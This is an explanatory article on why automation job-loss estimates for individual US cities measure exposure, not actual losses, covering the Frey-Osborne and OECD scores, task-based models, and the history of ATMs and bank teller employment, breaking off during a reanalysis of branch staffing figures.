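# Why job losses from automation are hard to estimate for a single city, and what happened to bank tellers

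## What a city's job-loss estimate measures and how it is calculated

Researchers, consultancies and governments publish estimates of how many jobs in a particular city automation or artificial intelligence (AI) could take over. Most use the same method. The researcher scores every occupation for how far machines could do its work, looks up how many people in the city work in each one, and averages the scores over the local workforce. The result is a percentage, such as 54% for Boston or 68% for Las Vegas. It estimates how far machines could do the city's work, but readers can easily mistake it for the share of jobs the city will lose.

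The estimate measures how technology could affect the jobs that exist at one date. A forecast of job losses would also have to account for prices, demand, hiring, and people moving between jobs and cities. Such adjustments have led to unexpected results before. The number of bank tellers in the United States held up for decades while cash machines spread, and fell only after 2010.

### Four quantities under one headline

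A *task* is one piece of work within a job, such as counting cash or advising a customer. An *occupation* is a category that official statistics use to group jobs with similar tasks. Suppose an insurer in a mid-sized city employs 1,000 claims clerks, and new software can handle about half of their tasks.

*Exposure* is how much of an occupation's work a technology could affect, whether it replaces the worker or assists them. All 1,000 clerks have an exposure of about one half from the day the software goes on sale, even if the insurer never buys it.

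*Displacement* is the loss of particular jobs or tasks to a technology, not counting any offsetting gains. The insurer buys the software and cuts 200 posts, so displacement is 200 jobs.

*Net employment change* is jobs gained minus jobs lost, from all causes, over a stated period. In the same year, the insurer hires 50 people to check the software's decisions, and a hospital in the city adds 90 jobs for unrelated reasons. The city's net employment change for the year is a loss of 60 jobs.

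*Unemployment* counts people who have no job and are looking for one. Of the 200 clerks, 110 move into the new posts, 30 retire, 20 leave the city and 40 are still searching at the end of the year. Newcomers take the other 30 posts. The 40 clerks still searching are the city's *technological unemployment*, which is unemployment caused by technology doing work that people were paid to do.

In this example of a single software purchase, 1,000 workers are exposed, 200 are displaced, the net loss is 60 jobs, and 40 people are out of work. No fixed ratio connects these numbers. If the hospital had added 200 jobs, there would have been a net gain of 50 jobs, but 200 workers would still have been displaced. The standard estimate for a city measures exposure, which is usually the largest of the four numbers.

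### Where the inputs come from

Most US "city" estimates cover a *metropolitan area*, which is a city and the surrounding places tied to it by commuting. A figure for Boston therefore includes many suburban jobs.

The job counts come from Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics, a federal survey of employers. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technical Notes for May 2025 OEWS Estimates*, the survey covers wage and salary workers in nonfarm establishments and produces figures for roughly 530 metropolitan and nonmetropolitan areas. The bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics May 2025 Survey Methods* puts the number of occupations at over 800. The counts exclude self-employed people and farm workers. Employers report jobs at the workplace, whereas unemployment statistics count people where they live. The May 2024 figures switched to areas based on the 2020 Census,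 including some new metropolitan areas, according to a Labor Department notice in the American Immigration Lawyers Association's *OFLC Issues Technical Release Notes for the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics* (2025). Because boundaries change, two estimates for the same city a few years apart may cover different areas.

The scores usually start from O\*NET, an online database developed for the US Department of Labor that describes what people in each occupation do and what the work demands of them. As of the August 2026 release, O\*NET's *What's New?* counts 912 occupations with data from workers in those jobs and from occupational experts, including ratings of each task's importance and frequency. The database has one entry per occupation for the whole country, so a bookkeeper in Boston gets the same score as a bookkeeper in Las Vegas.

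### The formula

With a score for each occupation and a count of local jobs, the estimate for a city is

E = Σ (score of occupation × occupation's share of local employment),

where Σ means adding up over all occupations. It is a weighted average. An invented example with two occupation groups shows how it behaves. Office professionals have a score of 0.2, manual and service workers a score of 0.8. Professionals hold 40% of the jobs in a large city and 20% in a small one.

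| | Score | Share, large city | Score × share | Share, small city | Score × share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office professionals | 0.2 | 40% | 0.08 | 20% | 0.04 |
| Manual and service workers | 0.8 | 60% | 0.48 | 80% | 0.64 |
| **E** | | | **0.56** | | **0.68** |

The small city's estimate is 0.12 higher only because of its mix of jobs. The calculation uses no data on the city's employers, wages, schools or growth. If the city has 100,000 jobs, someone can multiply by 0.68 and report that 68,000 are at stake, but this adds no information.

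What E means depends on what the scores mean, which is less settled than the arithmetic. If a score is the probability that machines could take over an entire occupation, E is the expected share of employment in such occupations. If a score is the fraction of a job's tasks that machines could do, E is the average of those fractions, and it could be 0.56 even if machines could not do all of any job. *Opening the Frey/Osborne Black Box* (Brandes and Wattenhofer, 2016) raises this problem with the best-known set of scores. It notes that a job that is 100% automatable must consist entirely of automatable tasks, but that it is unclear what a score of 87% implies about any one task. The paper also works back from the scores to the tasks and reports some results as suspicious, such as 96% for compensation and benefits managers.

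### Why one national figure was 47% and another 9%

The scores come from *The Future of Employment* (2013), by the Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne. With a group of machine-learning specialists, they labelled the 70 occupations they felt most sure about as either 1 or 0. A 1 meant that, given enough data, state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment could perform every task in the job. They then chose nine O\*NET variables for abilities and conditions that machines handled badly, such as manual dexterity, originality, negotiation, and caring for others, and trained a statistical model to predict the labels from them. They used the model to estimate the probability of a label of 1 for each of the 702 occupations in their data.

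Frey and Osborne checked the model by training it on half of the labelled occupations and testing it on the other half, and they repeated this a hundred times. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled not automatable, the model gave the first a higher probability of being automatable about 89% of the time. This is good agreement with the labels, but the check did not test whether the labels were right. Frey and Osborne accept that the true label for an occupation is known only once somebody has automated it.

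"The Future of Employment" (Frey and Osborne, 2013) classed an occupation as "high risk" if its estimated probability of automation exceeded 0.7. The paper's headline figure, 47%, is the share of US employment in those occupations. Another 19% was in occupations with probabilities between 0.3 and 0.7, and 33% was in occupations below 0.3. The paper describes the high-risk jobs as potentially automatable "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", and makes no attempt to estimate how many jobs would actually be automated.

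In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) started from the same scores but estimated that only 9% of US workers scored 70% or higher. They argued that people in the same occupation do different tasks. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping and auditing clerks a score of 98%, yet only 24% of these clerks had jobs that involved neither group work nor face-to-face contact. Retail salespeople had a score of 92%, yet only 4% had jobs that involved neither. Arntz and colleagues therefore used an international survey of adult skills in which workers reported their own tasks. They attached the occupation scores to the US respondents, estimated how the scores varied with each person's tasks and other characteristics, and used that relationship to predict a new score for each worker.

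Much of the gap between 47% and 9% comes from the 70% threshold for "high risk". Frey and Osborne's scores cluster near the two ends of the scale, while the individual scores of Arntz and colleagues cluster in the middle, with a US average of 38%. If a large group of jobs moves from just above the threshold to just below it, the share counted as high risk falls sharply but the average score barely changes. In the invented small city, 80% of workers are at "high risk" under the 0.7 rule. If the score for manual and service work is cut from 0.8 to 0.69, that share drops to zero, while E falls only from 0.68 to 0.59.

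Variation within occupations also explains only part of the gap. A later article, *Revisiting the Risk of Automation* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage, 2017), held the rest of the calculation fixed and found that allowing for this variation lowered the US figure from 38% to 9%. (This 38% is a share of jobs, unlike the average score above.) The rest of the gap, from 47% to 38%, presumably comes from the different data and the coarser occupational categories.

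Osborne and Frey (2018), in *Automation and the future of work*, were not persuaded by the 9% calculation. They doubted that the work of cashiers or truck drivers differs much from one employer to the next, and expected firms to simplify tasks so that machines could do them. They also pointed out that the calculation used workers' sex, age, education and income as inputs, so a female taxi driver with a doctorate would count as less likely to be replaced by a self-driving car than a man who had driven for decades.

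The last objection is strong. Pay and schooling may stand in for tasks that the survey missed, but they are not themselves a reason why a machine could or could not do the work. Predictions from a regression also bunch closer to the average than the scores that went into it, so some jobs would have fallen below 70% in any case. But the finding about bookkeepers and sales staff does not depend on the regression, since it comes from a separate survey of what these people do, and it is hard to reconcile with a score of 98% for *every* task in the job. So 9% is probably too low as a correction of 47%, though the criticism behind it is sound. Osborne and Frey mention another OECD study that left out the demographic variables and reached 14%, with the median job at 48%.

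None of these figures is a forecast. Osborne and Frey wrote that their study "wasn't even a prediction" and described it as an estimate of how exposed existing jobs were. In one of their examples, the specialists had labelled waiters as not automatable, but the model classified them as automatable. Osborne and Frey think the model was right because Eatsa, a restaurant chain without waiters, opened in 2016. One such chain is decent evidence that machines can do the work, but very weak evidence of how many waiters will lose their jobs.

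### From national scores to cities

Frank, Sun and colleagues (2018) extended the estimate from the nation to cities in *Small cities face greater impact from automation*. They used 2014 employment data for about 700 occupations in some 380 US urban areas, treating neighbouring metropolitan areas as one city where official statistics combine them. For each city, they multiplied each occupation's share of local employment by Frey and Osborne's probability and added up the products, as in the formula above, and called the result "expected job impact".

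Every city's E fell between about one half and three quarters, above the national figure of 47%. The difference comes mainly from how the two numbers are calculated. The 47% is the share of employment in jobs that score above 0.7, whereas E averages all the scores, including those of the many jobs in the middle and low bands, so the two would differ even if the whole country were one city. Frank and colleagues remark only that Frey and Osborne used national statistics.

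E tended to be lower in larger cities, the finding that gave the paper its title. It was 0.65 for the 50 smallest cities taken together and 0.60 for the 50 largest. Across all the cities, the correlation between E and the logarithm of city size was −0.53, and E was about 3.2 percentage points lower for each tenfold increase in employment.

To see which occupations produced the gap, Frank and colleagues split it by occupation. Each occupation contributes its score minus the large cities' average, multiplied by the difference in its employment share. In the invented example, the small city's shortage of professionals contributes (0.2 − 0.56) × (−0.2) = 0.072 and its surplus of manual and service workers contributes (0.8 − 0.56) × 0.2 = 0.048, which add up to the gap of 0.12. In the real data, too, most of the gap came from differences in low-scoring occupations. Cashiers were the largest single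 contributor, since small cities have relatively more of them. Software developers also widened the gap, because they score low and small cities have relatively fewer of them. Schoolteachers narrowed it, because they score low but are more common in small cities. Frank and colleagues' estimates imply that a city with twice the employment has about 2.6 times as many workers in the group of technical occupations that includes mathematicians and chemists.

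City size, however, is a weak guide to any one place, because it accounts for only a little over a quarter of the variation in E. In the supplement to their preprint, *Small cities face greater impact from automation*, Frank, Sun and colleagues (2017) compare Boston, where E is 0.54, with Las Vegas, where it is 0.68. Both cities are large, yet the gap in E between them is nearly three times the gap between the 50 largest and the 50 smallest cities. Frank and colleagues accounted for 66% of the variation by adding income, education, output per head and several measures of how specialised a city's jobs and skills are. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because they derived the specialisation measures from the same local job counts used to calculate E, and took the skills from the same database used for the scores.

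The researchers checked in three ways whether small cities still had higher job-loss estimates. First, they replaced Frey and Osborne's probabilities with the lower ones from Arntz and colleagues. Small cities still had higher estimates, but the correlation with city size weakened to −0.26, so size accounted for about 7% of the variation. Second, they added random errors to every occupation's probability, 500 times for each size of error. The correlation stayed negative even with errors of up to 0.5 in either direction, on a scale from 0 to 1. Third, they deleted occupations at random, and no trial reversed the pattern until half of the occupations had been removed.

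The random-error check is weaker than it looks because independent errors in hundreds of occupations largely cancel out in an average. An error shared by a whole family of occupations would not cancel, and such errors are more likely because the scores rest on a shared judgement about which abilities machines lack. If that judgement becomes outdated, the scores of all office professionals change together. This has since happened with scores for generative AI, some of which put large cities at the top of the ranking.

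Frank and colleagues could not test their estimates against actual outcomes. They wrote in the supplement that the ranking of cities seemed sensible, with technology and research centres at low risk and places that depend on tourism or farming at high risk, but that only time could validate the absolute proportions. In the article, they asked readers who distrusted the absolute level of risk to use the scores to compare risk between cities.

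The researchers also stated that E need not correspond to lost jobs. It covers both unemployment caused by technology and changes in an occupation's mix of skills while the same people stay employed, so it may bear no relation to net employment. Net employment, they wrote, depends on the supply of cheap labour, on regulation, and on how much more customers buy once workers become more efficient. Much of this caution was lost when the work reached a wider public. Kellogg Insight's *How Will Automation Affect Different U.S. Cities?* (2018), an article from the business school where one of the co-authors taught, correctly explained the score as an average likelihood that automation would affect a job. A few paragraphs later, however, it treated exposure as displacement, saying that Las Vegas "could see 68 percent of its jobs automated" and that the researchers had predicted "how many workers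 would be displaced".

The original paper's method also can't establish an upper bound for technological unemployment in cities, although Frank and colleagues say they provide one by measuring relative impact. An upper bound depends on the absolute level of the estimates, which they had advised sceptical readers to set aside. Using the scores of Arntz and colleagues instead would lower the bound considerably without any change in a city's economy. The bound also assumes that job losses stay within the exposed work, but they can spread to the shops and services where displaced workers used to spend their pay.

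Frank and colleagues describe their estimate as a ceiling rather than a prediction because of what happened to bank tellers. They recall that teller employment rose because cash machines made branches cheaper to open and run, even though the machines had seemed certain to reduce the number of tellers. The tellers' work shifted towards managing customer relationships and giving investment advice. Frank and colleagues therefore use "impact" to mean the size of the change in skills that a city has to cope with, which could be large even if the city has no net loss of jobs.

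## How automation changes the tasks within an occupation

When a machine takes over some of an occupation's tasks, the rest of the job changes too, and the number of people an employer still needs depends largely on how it changes. Exposure scores don't reflect these changes because they treat an occupation's tasks as fixed. Economists analyse the changes with the *task model*, in which a job is a bundle of tasks and employers give each task to the person or machine that does it at lower cost.

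### The task model

In another version of the insurer example, the 1,000 claims clerks handle 8,000 claims a day. A clerk spends an hour on each claim, with 36 minutes for entering details and comparing documents and 24 minutes for talking to the customer and deciding what to pay. Software then takes over the data entry and document comparison, which is 60% of the work. A clerk can now handle 20 claims a day instead of eight, and spends the whole day talking to customers and making decisions.

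The software took over the paperwork because that part of the job follows rules. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) called a task *routine* if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. In nonroutine tasks, people cannot state the rules well enough to program them. They assumed that computers replace people more readily in routine tasks, that neither kind of task can fully replace the other, and that more routine work makes nonroutine work more productive. A lawyer, for example, does better research when a computer has searched the literature. Under these assumptions, as computers get cheaper, people do less routine work and demand for their nonroutine work rises.

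"The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change" (2003) gave driving through city traffic and reading scrawled handwriting on a cheque as examples of nonroutine tasks. Machines now do both, and generative AI does a good deal of writing and programming, so whether a task is routine no longer determines whether a machine can do it. But a job is still a bundle of tasks, and if a machine takes over some of them while people are still needed for the rest, employment depends on what happens to the rest.

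Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, divide automation's impact on the demand for labour into three effects. One is displacement. The *productivity effect* is the extra demand for labour in the remaining tasks when automation makes production cheaper. The *reinstatement effect* comes from new tasks in which people have an advantage over machines. In the insurer's case, lower premiums might bring in more customers and therefore more claims, and clerks might spend 12 minutes per claim reviewing the software's work.

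| | Minutes of clerk's time per claim | Claims a day | Clerks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 60 | 8,000 | 1,000 |
| Displacement only | 24 | 8,000 | 400 |
| With the new reviewing task | 36 | 8,000 | 600 |
| With the new task and more claims | 36 | 10,000 | 750 |

These numbers are all invented, and different ones could leave the insurer with more clerks than before. At 36 minutes per claim, it would need all 1,000 clerks again if claims rose to about 13,300 a day. Lower prices raise sales much more for some products than for others.

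The gains may not match the losses. Acemoglu and Restrepo used industry data to estimate the effects for the United States, and attributed the slower growth of employment over the preceding three decades to a weaker reinstatement effect, slower productivity growth and faster displacement, especially in manufacturing. New tasks may also appear in a different place from the people who need them. *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026) traces new kinds of work to surges in demand in particular places and periods. A city that loses clerical tasks may therefore wait a long time for new ones, or see them go to another city.

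### Why 60% of tasks is not 60% of workers

In the table, a 60% loss of tasks leads to a 60% loss of jobs only in the row for displacement alone. That result also depends on the automated tasks taking up 60% of working time. If software can do six of a clerk's ten tasks, but those six take three hours of an eight-hour day, it saves 37.5% of the clerk's time.

The order of the tasks also affects how much time automation saves. Suppose a clerk processes each claim in ten steps of six minutes each. Software can do six of the steps, so the exposure score is 60% regardless of their order. The clerk has to spend four minutes checking the software's work each time it finishes a run of consecutive steps. If all six steps are consecutive, the clerk checks once, and the software saves 32 minutes per claim. If steps that need a person split the six into five runs, the checks take 20 minutes and the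 software saves only 16.

There is some evidence that how much of a job AI does depends on how the job's steps are arranged. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) found that the steps AI carries out tend to come in chains, and that AI does less of a job when the steps exposed to it are scattered. The paper also found that AI is more likely to carry out a step if it already does the neighbouring one. Estimates that score each step separately can therefore be too high when exposed steps are scattered, or too low because AI may do a step that looks safe on its own if it does the steps next to it. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), a review of measures of exposure to AI, concludes that scores which treat tasks as independent will be systematically wrong about which jobs are at risk.

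Tasks can also depend on each other because doing one badly can reduce the value of the rest. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, notes that nobody wants a cook who follows only most of the steps in a recipe. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, model jobs in which the quality of the whole is the product of the quality of each task, so one badly done task spoils the result. The paper's title refers to the small rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*.

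Suppose an analyst has eight hours to write a report that involves four tasks, and the report's quality is the product of the four tasks' qualities. A task's quality is 1 if the analyst spends four hours on it and 0.5 if the analyst spends two. If the analyst divides the day equally, the report's quality is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.06. If a machine takes over two of the tasks and also does each at a quality of 0.5, the analyst can spend four hours on each of the other two. The report's quality then rises to 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 0.25, four times what it was before.

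Gans and Goldfarb infer that exposure indices overstate displacement when tasks depend on each other in this way, because the indices add up the risk task by task. In their model, partial automation can even raise workers' income. This result is theoretical and holds only while some tasks still need a person.

### A bottleneck in software development

Software development is a good test because AI has greatly changed one part of the work and researchers can observe the later stages. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week a year earlier, because by the time of adoption many developers who appeared not to use AI were using it privately.

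Tools that complete code as the developer types raised the number of commits, or recorded sets of changes, by about 40%. The increase was 140% for developers who also used agents that write code alongside them, and 180% once they added agents that work on their own. The gains were smaller at later stages of development. Developers using all three kinds of tool worked on about 50% more projects but put out only 30% more releases, the packaged versions meant for users.

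Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the people who still have to review changes and prepare releases. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows. This number measures how easily one input can replace another, and at zero the two would have to rise in fixed proportion. A simplified version of their model, with a single stage and equal weights, shows how severe the limit is:

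Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where Y is final output, A is the work AI helps to produce and H is the human effort that follows. The exponent −3 is 1 − 1/0.25. All three start at 1. If A rises to 2.8, as commits did, and H stays the same, Y rises to 1.24. If A becomes infinite, Y reaches only 1.26. Almost any further gain has to come from the human stage, either because people put more work into it or because AI takes over part of that as well.

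The study counts a minor update and a major new version each as one release, so it may understate how much more the developers produced. Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads, and their data leave out most software that companies write for their own use. In four large app marketplaces, they found that the number of new apps had generally risen but total use of new apps in their first three months had not.

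The 30% figure also doesn't show that programmers' jobs are safe, because the study measured activity and output, not employment. If a company can write code with far less labour but sells only slightly more software, it may need fewer people to write code, even while its reviewers are overworked. A bottleneck at review protects reviewers' jobs, but it can put other jobs at greater risk by limiting the growth in output that might have kept those people employed.

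### People with the same job title

Workers in the same occupation have long done different mixes of tasks, which is part of why the 47% and 9% estimates differ. According to the Labor Department's 1976 handbook of occupations, described in a 2003 study by Autor and colleagues, secretaries typed, took shorthand and dealt with callers, but the time they spent on each task varied by type of organisation. A word processor would have changed the job much more in an office where the secretary mostly typed than in one where the secretary mainly received visitors. Word processors could therefore have affected two cities quite differently even if both had the same number of secretaries.

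How automation affects workers also depends on which tasks they do well. *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2026) presents a model in which automating one task makes the remaining tasks more important. When the insurer's software takes over the paperwork, a claims clerk who is quick with documents but awkward with customers loses, while a colleague with the opposite strengths gains. Freund and Mann estimated how such skills are distributed and projected the effects of generative AI on wages. In their projections, workers with moderate exposure gain on average and those with high exposure lose, with wide differences within occupations. These are not observed wages, but they are a reason to doubt that harm rises steadily with the exposure score.

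### Losing the easy tasks or the expert ones

Employment can grow in one occupation and shrink in another even if both lose the same share of their tasks. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) attribute the difference to how much training and knowledge the lost tasks required. They assume that workers can do any task up to their own level of expertise but none above it, and that everyone in an occupation must do all of its remaining tasks. Under these assumptions, only workers with enough expertise for the hardest remaining task can do the job.

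If a machine takes over the easier tasks, workers spend more of their time on the difficult ones. They become more productive and their pay rises, but fewer people are qualified. If the machine takes over the expert tasks, people with less training can enter the occupation, so employment rises and pay falls. All these changes are relative to the rest of the economy.

Autor and Thompson's main example compares two clerical occupations that both involved a lot of routine work computers could do. Accounting clerks lost mostly simple bookkeeping tasks and kept the problem-solving. Inventory clerks lost tasks such as computing prices and kept the counting, stocking and weighing.

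| | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Pay is adjusted for inflation. The number of accounting clerks fell by almost a third while their pay rose by 39%. The number of inventory clerks nearly tripled and their pay fell by 13%. A city estimate based on exposure would have counted both groups towards the same total of threatened jobs. (One recent index for cities builds on the expertise account.)

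Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 occupations by comparing the government's task descriptions from 1977 with those from 2018. They used a language model to match descriptions with similar meanings, and counted a 1977 task as removed if it had no close match in 2018. File clerks, for instance, no longer operated keypunch machines and instead entered data into computer systems. Autor and Thompson measured expertise by how rare and specialised the words in a description were, reasoning that official writers use a word like "conduit" only when a plain one will not do.

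Wages rose by about 18% for each standard deviation by which an occupation's required expertise increased. With the number of tasks held constant, a rise in required expertise of a tenth of a standard deviation went with a fall in employment of about 5% per decade. Separately, an occupation with 10% more tasks had about 14% more employment. So losing tasks tends to shrink an occupation, as the exposure estimates imply, but losing expert tasks can offset this by making more people qualified for the work.

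The wage results are more convincing than the employment results. On their own, changes in expertise accounted for only about 2% of the variation in employment growth between occupations. Autor and Thompson also assume that cheaper output always raises sales enough to increase employment. They acknowledge that accounting clerks may have declined because businesses need a limited amount of bookkeeping. In that case, the number of clerks fell mainly because each could do more, not because qualified people were scarce.

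In a further test, they predicted changes in expertise from the routine tasks each occupation had in 1977. The predicted changes had no detectable effect on employment across all the usable occupations. A clear effect appeared only after they dropped four occupations whose employment had collapsed: telephone operators, office machine operators, textile machine operators, and operators of lathes and similar machines. Dropping them is defensible because the model assumes that every job contains some tasks that machines cannot do. But someone estimating a city's job losses would especially want to know about these occupations.

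### How much task content has changed

Comparing 1977 with 2018 also shows how much work changed within occupations. Routine tasks fell from 50% of listed tasks to 32%. They made up 66% of the tasks that disappeared, while abstract tasks, such as analysis and management, made up 77% of the new ones. These percentages count a task in a small occupation as heavily as one in a large occupation. When Autor and Thompson weighted the tasks by employment, the routine share fell only from 42% to 36%. The weighted figures better reflect what happened to the typical worker, and they suggest a much slower change. Both sets of figures depend on comparing two databases written in different styles and on a language model that sorted the tasks into categories. The researchers checked 100 of its classifications and agreed with 89.

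*The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* measured changes in tasks within occupations by comparing the 1977 and 1991 editions of a government dictionary of occupations, for which job analysts had re-examined the work. Occupations where computer use grew fastest had larger falls in routine mental tasks and larger increases in nonroutine ones. Routine manual tasks showed no such pattern.

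Autor, Levy and Murnane calculated that changes in tasks linked to computers raised the demand for graduates, measured as the college-educated share of workers, by 3.7 percentage points per decade between 1980 and 1998. About 1.5 of those points came from changes within occupations, which a calculation based on fixed occupation scores would miss. This is an estimate of what the spread of computers alone would have done. The changes that analysts recorded within occupations had no net effect on the demand for graduates, because shifts in different kinds of task cancelled out. The direction of change within occupations is therefore better established than its size.

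### When the occupation itself shrinks

Exposure can also understate job losses, although most of the arguments so far suggest that it overstates them. When telephone switching became automatic, too little of the operators' job was left for them to move on to more expert work. *Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, gives a reason why losses may come late and suddenly. Doing one task often makes a worker better at related ones, so workers may keep doing some tasks that a machine could do, and automating the first few tasks has little effect. Once machines can do the rest of the group, there is no longer this reason to keep people on those tasks, and the employer automates them all. Years of stable employment would then be poor evidence that an occupation is safe.

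Employers can also redraw the boundaries between jobs. Autor and Thompson take the bundle of tasks in each job as given, arguing that some tasks are hard to hand over. For example, professionals file their own expense claims because only the traveller knows why he or she took a taxi. But Gans (2026) argues in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* that AI can change the bundles without automating any task, by reducing the information lost when work passes from one person to another. He also shows that a senior job can survive while the junior job that included the automated task disappears. Suppose the insurer gives its software to the senior adjusters, who approve large payments, and has them talk to the customers as well. It then no longer needs any clerks, even though the software can do only 60% of a clerk's work.

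Cost also affects which tasks are automated. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) presents an index of how readily developers could train AI to do a job by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns through trial and error. According to the paper, the index does not predict net employment, partly because that depends on whether the wages saved would cover the cost of building the training environment. A task that only a few hundred people do may therefore stay with them for years after a machine could have learned it, even though automating it would be worth great expense if millions of people did it.

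Klein Teeselink and Carey analysed hundreds of millions of job postings in 39 countries from before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. According to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026), postings fell by an average of 6.1% in occupations with many tasks exposed to AI, but equally exposed jobs could fare quite differently depending on which tasks AI could do. Postings reflect how many people employers want to hire, so they can fall without anyone losing a job.

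Judging by their job description, bank tellers looked more like telephone operators than accounting clerks. Autor and Thompson classified every task in the 1977 description as routine, and they had to leave tellers out of their test because there were no non-routine tasks from which to calculate an expected change. Yet the number of tellers held up for decades, partly because banks gave them other work.

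## Cash machines and US bank tellers from the 1970s to 2010

Before cash machines, bank customers went to a teller to withdraw money, deposit cheques or ask for a balance. According to *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (Oks, 2026), the job required a high-school diploma and about a month of training in counting cash, processing cheques and settling the accounts at the end of the day. Cash machines, or automated teller machines (ATMs), took over two of the most common tasks, paying out cash and accepting deposits.

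Cash machines caught on slowly. Chemical Bank installed the first one in the United States on Long Island in 1969, according to economist Timothy Taylor's blog, Conversable Economist. Citibank made a $50 million push in 1977, but most customers at one branch in Queens still preferred to queue for a teller, according to a newspaper report that Oks quotes. According to *Changes in the Distribution of Banking Offices*, by Avery, Bostic and colleagues, there were a few thousand machines in 1975 and 123,000 in 1995. The paper also cites an estimate that a teller transaction cost more than three times as much as one at a machine.

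By 1995 cash machines were doing much of the work of tellers. *Where Have All the Tellers Gone?* (Craig, 1997) reports 10 billion cash-machine transactions in 1995, or about 11,000 a month for every bank and savings office in the country. According to Finextra's *Branches hold strong in face of digital onslaught*, tellers in an average office handled about 11,700 transactions a month in 1992 and 6,400 in 2013. Not every machine transaction replaced a visit to a teller, because people can withdraw smaller sums more often when a machine is open day and night.

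### What people expected

According to *ATMs Didn’t Reduce Tellers, But Today’s Tech Will*, a blog post by the software company MX, the *New York Times* reported a view in 1973 that machines would replace up to 75% of tellers. This second-hand report of one article is weak evidence of what most experts believed. The forecasts of the 1990s are better documented. By 1996, total bank employment had fallen by more than 6% from its 1989 peak, and Craig reported that some analysts expected banks to lose as many as 400,000 more jobs within a decade.

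In *Potential Employment Effects of the Restructuring of Retail Banking*, Radecki (1997) estimated how many jobs could be lost if every commercial bank in New York State halved its number of branches and ran half of the remaining ones in supermarkets. He assumed that a conventional branch had the equivalent of 12 full-time employees and a supermarket branch had six. As much as a tenth of the state's 208,000 commercial-bank jobs could go, with New York City hit harder than the rest of the state. This estimate is very rough. Radecki also wrote that the change could halve employment in retail banking, where large regional banks had about half their staff, and together these figures would give a loss of a quarter.

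Contrary to what the calculation assumed, the number of commercial-bank offices nationwide rose by 27% between 1994 and 2006, according to Hannan and Hanweck's *Recent Trends in the Number and Size of Bank Branches* (2008).

### Bessen's explanation

In the best-known account of why teller jobs survived, *Toil and Technology*, the economist James Bessen (2015) argues that cash machines let banks run each branch with fewer tellers. In the average urban market, the number per branch fell from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. Because branches were cheaper to operate, banks opened more of them to compete for customers, and the number of urban branches rose by 43%. The work that machines could not do also became more valuable. Tellers handled less cash and spent more time getting to know customers, especially small businesses, and selling them profitable services.

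Autor (2015), in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, repeats this account and adds national totals. The number of US tellers rose from about 500,000 in 1980 to 550,000 in 2010, while the number of cash machines grew from about 100,000 in 1995 to 400,000 in 2010. Autor also mentions that deregulation encouraged banks to open branches, and he warns against treating the case as typical. But Bessen (2016), in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, found that employment generally grew faster in occupations that used computers more, and suggests that tellers may be more typical than exceptional.

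President Obama cited cash machines in 2011 as an example of businesses managing with fewer workers, while Vice President Vance later cited tellers as a reason not to fear automation. The reassuring argument usually combines three claims: the number of tellers did not collapse, the machines caused the growth in branches, and tellers came to no harm. The evidence is much better for the first claim than for the other two.

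### Tellers per branch or employees per branch

Bessen's two figures do not produce a stable number of tellers. If each branch has 13/20 as many tellers and there are 1.43 times as many branches, the number of urban tellers changes by a factor of

13/20 × 1.43 = 0.93,

which is a fall of about 7%. To keep the number level, branches would have had to grow by 54%, because 20/13 is 1.54. Some retellings, including those of Oks and MX, start from 21 tellers per branch, which makes the implied fall about 11%.

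Bessen's figures probably count all branch employees, not just tellers. Hannan and Hanweck report that the number of employees per urban commercial-bank branch fell from about 20 in 1988 to a little over 13 in 2004, and that the number of such branches rose by 43%. These figures match Bessen's so closely that he very likely took his from this paper or from the same data, and that "employees" was changed to "tellers" at some point.

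Other evidence also makes twenty tellers per branch implausible. Radecki's conventional branch had only 12 full-time-equivalent staff in total. Osterberg and Sterk (1997), in *Do More Banking Offices Mean More Banking Services?*, count 63,167 bank offices in June 1988. With 20 tellers in each, they alone would have employed 1.26 million tellers, more than twice the national total of half a million. Dividing that total by the number of bank and savings offices that year gives about six tellers per office.

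The arithmetic above gives a fall of about 7% in all staff at urban commercial-bank branches. This figure is approximate because Hannan and Hanweck estimated staffing from official counts of establishments in size bands, such as 10 to 19 employees, and left out establishments with more than 100. Their staffing figures also end in 2004, while the 43% runs to 2006.

The 43% also overstates how many branches were new. Savings associations, which take deposits and lend mainly for mortgages, were losing branches rapidly in these years, and commercial banks took over some of those branches. When Hannan and Hanweck counted both kinds of institution, urban branches had increased by only 13%. A savings branch had about 13 employees in 1988, so if the urban mix of branches resembled the national one, the average across both kinds was about 18. By 2004 it was about 13. On that assumption, the total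 staff of urban branches fell by roughly a fifth (13/18 × 1.13 ≈ 0.82).

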